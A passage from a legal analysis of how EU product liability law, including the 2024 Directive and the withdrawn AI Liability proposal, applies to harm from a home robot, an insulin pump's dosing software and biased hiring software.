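Suppose the maker did send a speed cap in the sixth month and the family never installed it. According to a recital, the maker is not liable for a missing update if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. That seems hard on the grandfather, who does not own the robot. He should therefore base his claim on the original design. If the robot was already defective when the maker sold it, the family's failure to install the update is a third party's omission, which under article 13 does not reduce the maker's liability to him.

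Liability normally ends ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and under the recitals an AI system's continuous learning can count as one. If the robot went on sale in 2027 and changed substantially in 2031, the period would run to 2041 instead of 2037. But where safety law sets no other threshold, a change is substantial only if the maker did not foresee it in its first risk assessment. A maker that foresaw the danger could therefore escape liability sooner, although its own assessment would be strong evidence that the design was defective.

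### The development-risk defence

Under the 1985 Directive, a producer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect using the scientific and technical knowledge available when the producer put the product into circulation. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the producer's own ignorance is no excuse. Supporters of the defence thought it necessary for competition and new products, while opponents wanted to protect injured consumers.

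Danesi would keep the defence only in part. As long as a producer is responsible for updates, it has to add the discoveries needed to keep the product safe and useful, but not every improvement. Suppose nobody in 2027 could have known that praise makes this type of robot reckless, and researchers discover it in 2029. If the grandfather falls in 2028, the maker can use the defence. If he falls in 2030, the maker could still use it under the old rule, because only what could be known in 2027 counts. On Danesi's view the maker is liable, because it had time to send a correction.

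The 2024 wording is less clear than Danesi's rule. Article 11 refers to what was known when the product reached the market "or during the period" of the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer could argue that "or" lets it choose the earlier date. But the recital that explains the defence mentions only the period of control, which supports Danesi's rule.

Makers of learning products may struggle to use the defence in any case. Since Tay, anyone in the industry could have known that a system can learn harmful behaviour from its users, so a maker would have to show that some more specific cause could not have been discovered.

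Member states can also restrict the defence. Spain already denies it for medicines and food, and states may keep such exceptions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. States may also add exceptions for specific categories of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A state could deny the defence to makers of home robots if doing so met those conditions.

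## Whom the victim can sue, and what must be proved

The grandfather whom the robot knocked over knows which company made it and saw what it did to him, but two other victims have less information.

In one example, a diabetic man uses an insulin pump made by a South Korean manufacturer. A company in Dublin wrote the program that sets each dose. The program runs on a cloud company's servers, which receive the pump's glucose readings over the internet. The pump goes on sale in 2027, and one night in 2028 it gives him far too much insulin, causing a seizure that leaves permanent damage.

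The other is a woman who applies for a job as a warehouse manager in Seville. The employer's screening software learned from the firm's earlier hires, nearly all of them men. It ranks her near the bottom, and nobody reads her application.

### The businesses the patient can sue

The 1985 Directive made the producer liable, along with the importer if the producer was outside the European Community, and the supplier if the victim could identify neither. The 2022 product liability proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, lengthened the list. The European Parliament and Council kept it with small changes:

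- The manufacturer of the product, wherever it is based, including a company that sells someone else's product under its own name.
- The manufacturer of a defective component that the product's maker built in or agreed to. Software counts as a component, and so does a "related service", a digital service without which the product cannot perform one of its functions.
- If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the importer and the authorised representative, a firm in the Union with a written mandate to act for the manufacturer.
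- If the Union has neither, the fulfilment service provider, a logistics company that handles goods it does not own.
- Anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.
- If the victim can identify none of these in the Union, any distributor that fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.
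- An online marketplace, on the same terms as a distributor, but only if an average consumer would have thought that the platform, or a trader under its control, was the seller.

Danesi approves of the list, especially the inclusion of companies that supply software and digital services. Ortiz Fernández describes it as an order of preference, in which each business is liable only if the one before it is out of reach. In the final text, this is true of logistics companies, distributors and platforms, but the importer is liable alongside the manufacturer. The patient can therefore sue an importer in Rotterdam without first suing the manufacturer in Seoul. He can also sue the Dublin company, and each is liable to him for the whole sum.

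Gómez Ligüerre, whom Danesi quotes, doubts that logistics companies belong on the list, because a firm that stores or packs goods can hardly detect a defect in them. He thinks only the protection of victims could justify including them. That is a good enough reason, because without such a rule someone who orders a pump directly from abroad might have nobody in Europe to sue. Logistics companies can also refuse to handle goods from makers that have no representative in Europe.

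Under the rule on modification, a hospital that retrained the dosing program on its own patients' data and put the altered pumps into use could be liable as a manufacturer. It would escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not changed. Danesi thinks this is almost impossible to prove, since she can hardly imagine anyone altering an AI system only in part. She is probably right about a retrained model, because retraining changes numerical settings throughout the model. But the hospital could still show that the defect lay in another part of the pump, such as the battery.

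### Cloud storage as a logistics service

Danesi argues that cloud storage companies clearly fall within the definition of a logistics provider. Many AI systems cannot run without cloud storage, and she notes that very few companies supply it, among them Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The definition does not support her. It covers a business that offers at least two of four services: warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching a product. The Spanish word for the first, *almacenamiento*, can refer to storing data or goods, but "warehousing" in the equally authentic English text suggests goods. Storage is also only one of the two services required.

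Danesi could reply that software is now a product, so a company that keeps a program on its servers and delivers it to users is storing and dispatching a product. But the recitals from the European Parliament and Council describe firms that do much of an importer's work for goods from outside the Union, and a data centre does not do that work. Even if a court accepted the argument, it would not help this patient, because his pump has an importer.

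The cloud company fits better under the category of related services. If the pump cannot set a dose without the servers, a court could treat the cloud service as a component and hold its provider liable for a defect in it. The provider would answer that it only rents out computing capacity, and that the recitals exclude internet access for a similar reason. The Directive does not settle whether renting out computing capacity counts as a related service.

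### Disclosure and trade secrets

The patient still has to prove that a program he has never seen is defective. The Dublin company may claim the program as a trade secret, and even its engineers may be unable to explain why the program set that dose. Danesi warns that such opacity can make proof impossible and leave the victim without compensation.

Under the proposal, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible may ask the court to overcome the secrecy by ordering the defendant to disclose the evidence it holds. Danesi compares this threshold with the one for interim measures, which courts grant before trial if the claimed right appears to exist. But she then says that the victim must show a high degree of probability, which is more than the proposal requires. A patient who could show that much would have little need for the documents. It should be enough for him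 to show that the pump's log records a dose several times his usual one and that his doctor finds no other explanation for the seizure.

The final rule keeps the threshold and gives the patient more help in getting evidence. He can obtain documents that the company has to compile specially, and the court can require the company to present these in a form he can understand, if the cost is proportionate. The company can also ask him for evidence, such as his record of meals and exercise.

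Trade secrets do not automatically prevent disclosure. The judge considers them when deciding how much disclosure is proportionate, and can restrict who reads the documents or attends the hearings. Danesi adds that evidence can be kept confidential only from outsiders, because both parties are entitled to know and challenge the evidence behind a judgment.

Danesi regrets that the proposal gave judges no power to demand cooperation from third parties. If the patient sued only the importer, for example, the Dublin company would hold the key evidence without being a defendant. She contrasts this with the European Parliament's resolution of 20 October 2020, which would have required the producer of an AI system to give information to its operator or the victim. The 2024 Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. In Spain the gap is smaller than her criticism suggests, because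 the Civil Procedure Act already lets a court order third parties to produce documents essential to the judgment.

### Presumptions of defect and causation

If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It also presumes a defect in two other situations:

- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that exists to prevent this kind of harm. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks a legally required means of recording its own operation.
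- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

Once the patient establishes a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused his injury if the injury is typical of that defect. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

A huge overdose may well be an obvious malfunction, but a defect is harder to prove if the pump gives slightly too much insulin every night for months. The proposal had a further presumption for cases where technical or scientific complexity made proof excessively difficult. The court would presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant showed that the product had contributed to the damage, and that the product was likely defective or that a defect was a likely cause.

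Danesi finds the requirement of contribution paradoxical, because proving that the product contributed to the harm means proving causation, which is one of the things the court is supposed to presume. Her objection goes slightly too far, because the court would presume only that a flaw in the product caused the harm. Blood tests might show that insulin from the pump caused the seizure, without showing whether the pump gave it because of a flaw in the program or because the patient had fitted the sensor badly. The European Parliament and Council removed the requirement anyway.

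Danesi also thinks that this presumption brings the producer close to liability without a defect. She supports lightening the victim's burden, but wants courts to use the presumption only in exceptional cases, and only after trying to get the evidence through disclosure. The final text also puts disclosure first, since the presumption applies where excessive difficulties remain "despite the disclosure of evidence".

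This lighter burden of proof is now the exception, but it could become the usual route in claims over AI. The recitals mention machine learning and innovative medical devices as signs of complexity. The patient has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but he does not have to prove it or explain how the system works. He then needs to show only that a defect is likely. The producer's best defence will be records good enough to show what happened.

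Danesi suggests that courts judge whether a defect is likely by looking at whether the system is high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI. She accepts that a dangerous product is not necessarily defective. The classification is weak evidence of a defect because it reflects how serious an error would be more than how often errors occur. She also suggests, more usefully, that judges should order expert evidence on their own initiative and that courts need experts who specialise in AI.

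### Discrimination and full reparation

The patient can recover medical costs and lost earnings, and compensation for pain and suffering to the extent national law allows. Both the proposal and the final law also cover medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal data files. Danesi calls the wider range of harm that can be compensated one of the proposal's great advances, but still finds it insufficient.

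Danesi objects that the product liability proposal would not compensate someone whom discriminatory software rejects for a job, an example she takes from the Commission. The Commission answered that the AI Act would help prevent such violations, that victims could claim under national law, and that the AI liability proposal would make those claims easier. Danesi finds it very striking that the Union's most severe instrument of civil liability leaves out fundamental rights. The 2024 Directive did not change this, since according to its recitals, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely economic loss do not by themselves give rise to liability.

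But adding discrimination to the list of damage would not have been enough. A biased ranking is not unsafe in the usual sense, so it would hardly count as a defect. The Directive also makes the software's manufacturer liable, not the employer that rejected the applicant. If the rejection made her clinically depressed, she could claim for psychological injury, but she would still have to persuade a court that hiring software can be unsafe.

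Danesi contrasts the Directive's closed list with article 1740 of Argentina's Civil and Commercial Code, which requires full reparation. The person liable must restore the victim to her position before the harm, in money or in kind. Under article 1738, compensation covers lost opportunities and violations of personal rights. Suppose the job paid 24 million pesos a year and a fair process would have given the applicant one chance in four. A court that based damages on one year's pay would award a quarter of that, 6 million pesos, for the lost chance, and could add a sum for the injury to her dignity.

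The comparison is a little unfair to Europe. Article 1740 sets the amount of compensation once someone is liable on any ground, whereas the Directive governs one kind of claim and leaves the others to national law. Spanish courts also aim at full compensation.

### The AI liability proposal

The AI liability proposal was the 2022 text that could have helped the applicant. It covered non-contractual claims based on fault, as article 1 states in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*. Ortiz Fernández stresses that it created no liability of its own. National law would still have defined fault and damage, and the proposal would only have made them easier to prove. The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2022) describes how. The applicant's claim would have gone like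 this:

1. She asks the employer and the software's developer for evidence about the system. If they refuse, a court can order disclosure even before she sues, because hiring software is high-risk under the AI Act.
2. She proves that the defendant breached a duty of care, for example that the employer ignored the instructions for use. If the defendant disobeys a disclosure order, the court presumes the breach.
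3. If the breach is reasonably likely to have influenced the ranking, the court presumes that it did.
4. She proves that the ranking caused her loss.

The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gives AI recruitment as an example of where disclosure would help. A court could also order disclosure from a developer the victim was not suing, if she had first made every proportionate attempt to get the evidence from the defendant. Danesi found this power over third parties missing from the product liability proposal. EU Law Analysis (2023) points out that disclosure applied only to high-risk systems and that defendants could always rebut the presumption of causation.

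Danesi welcomed the proposal because critics had objected that the AI Act did not deal with civil liability, and because the proposal arrived together with the product liability reform. She also thought its rules could help courts interpret a new and difficult field. But she noted that the conditions for the presumptions were demanding. An employer that followed the instructions and had no reason to suspect bias would not have been at fault, so the presumption of causation would not have applied.

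The European Parliament's 2020 resolution went much further. It would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and required them to insure. Compensation would have been limited to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other harm. Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they proved that they had taken due care. The plan resembles Argentina's rules for owners and guardians, though Argentina sets no such limits.

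The Commission preferred to ease the burden of proof first and review later whether strict liability was needed. Its consultation drew 233 responses. Consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate.

### The withdrawal and the position in 2026

The proposal never became law. The European Commission's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2024) updated the draft to match the final AI Act, but on 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or try a different approach. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Axel Voss, the German member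 of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, called the decision a strategic mistake. Consumer and civil-society organisations asked the Commission to start work on new rules.

In 2026 the applicant must rely on national law and on EU anti-discrimination law, which helps her more than Danesi's objection implies. If she shows facts that suggest sex discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability for sex discrimination in hiring does not depend on fault. Spain's 2022 equal treatment law also presumes moral harm once a victim has proved discrimination. She therefore has a better claim against the employer than the fault-based one that the AI liability proposal would have made easier.

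Her main difficulty is finding the facts. In *Meister* (2012) the Court decided that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information can count against the employer. Data protection law gives her more access to information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) the Court held that people subject to a fully automated decision are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. She has a good case for such an explanation, since nobody read her application. If the company claims that explaining would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh those secrets against her right to an explanation.

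A claim against the developer is much harder. She has no contract with the developer and would probably have to prove it was careless without the help of the disclosure order that the proposal offered. A breach of the AI Act could have been useful evidence, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for hiring software until December 2027.

The liability of other deployers varies by country. The patient might want to sue the hospital that supplied his pump, but the hospital is not a manufacturer if it did not modify the pump. French law makes public hospitals liable without fault for defective equipment, and the Court of Justice accepted that rule in 2011 in the case of a 13-year-old burned by a heated mattress during surgery. In countries without such a rule, the patient has to prove that the hospital was careless, and the Directive's presumptions do not help him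 prove this.
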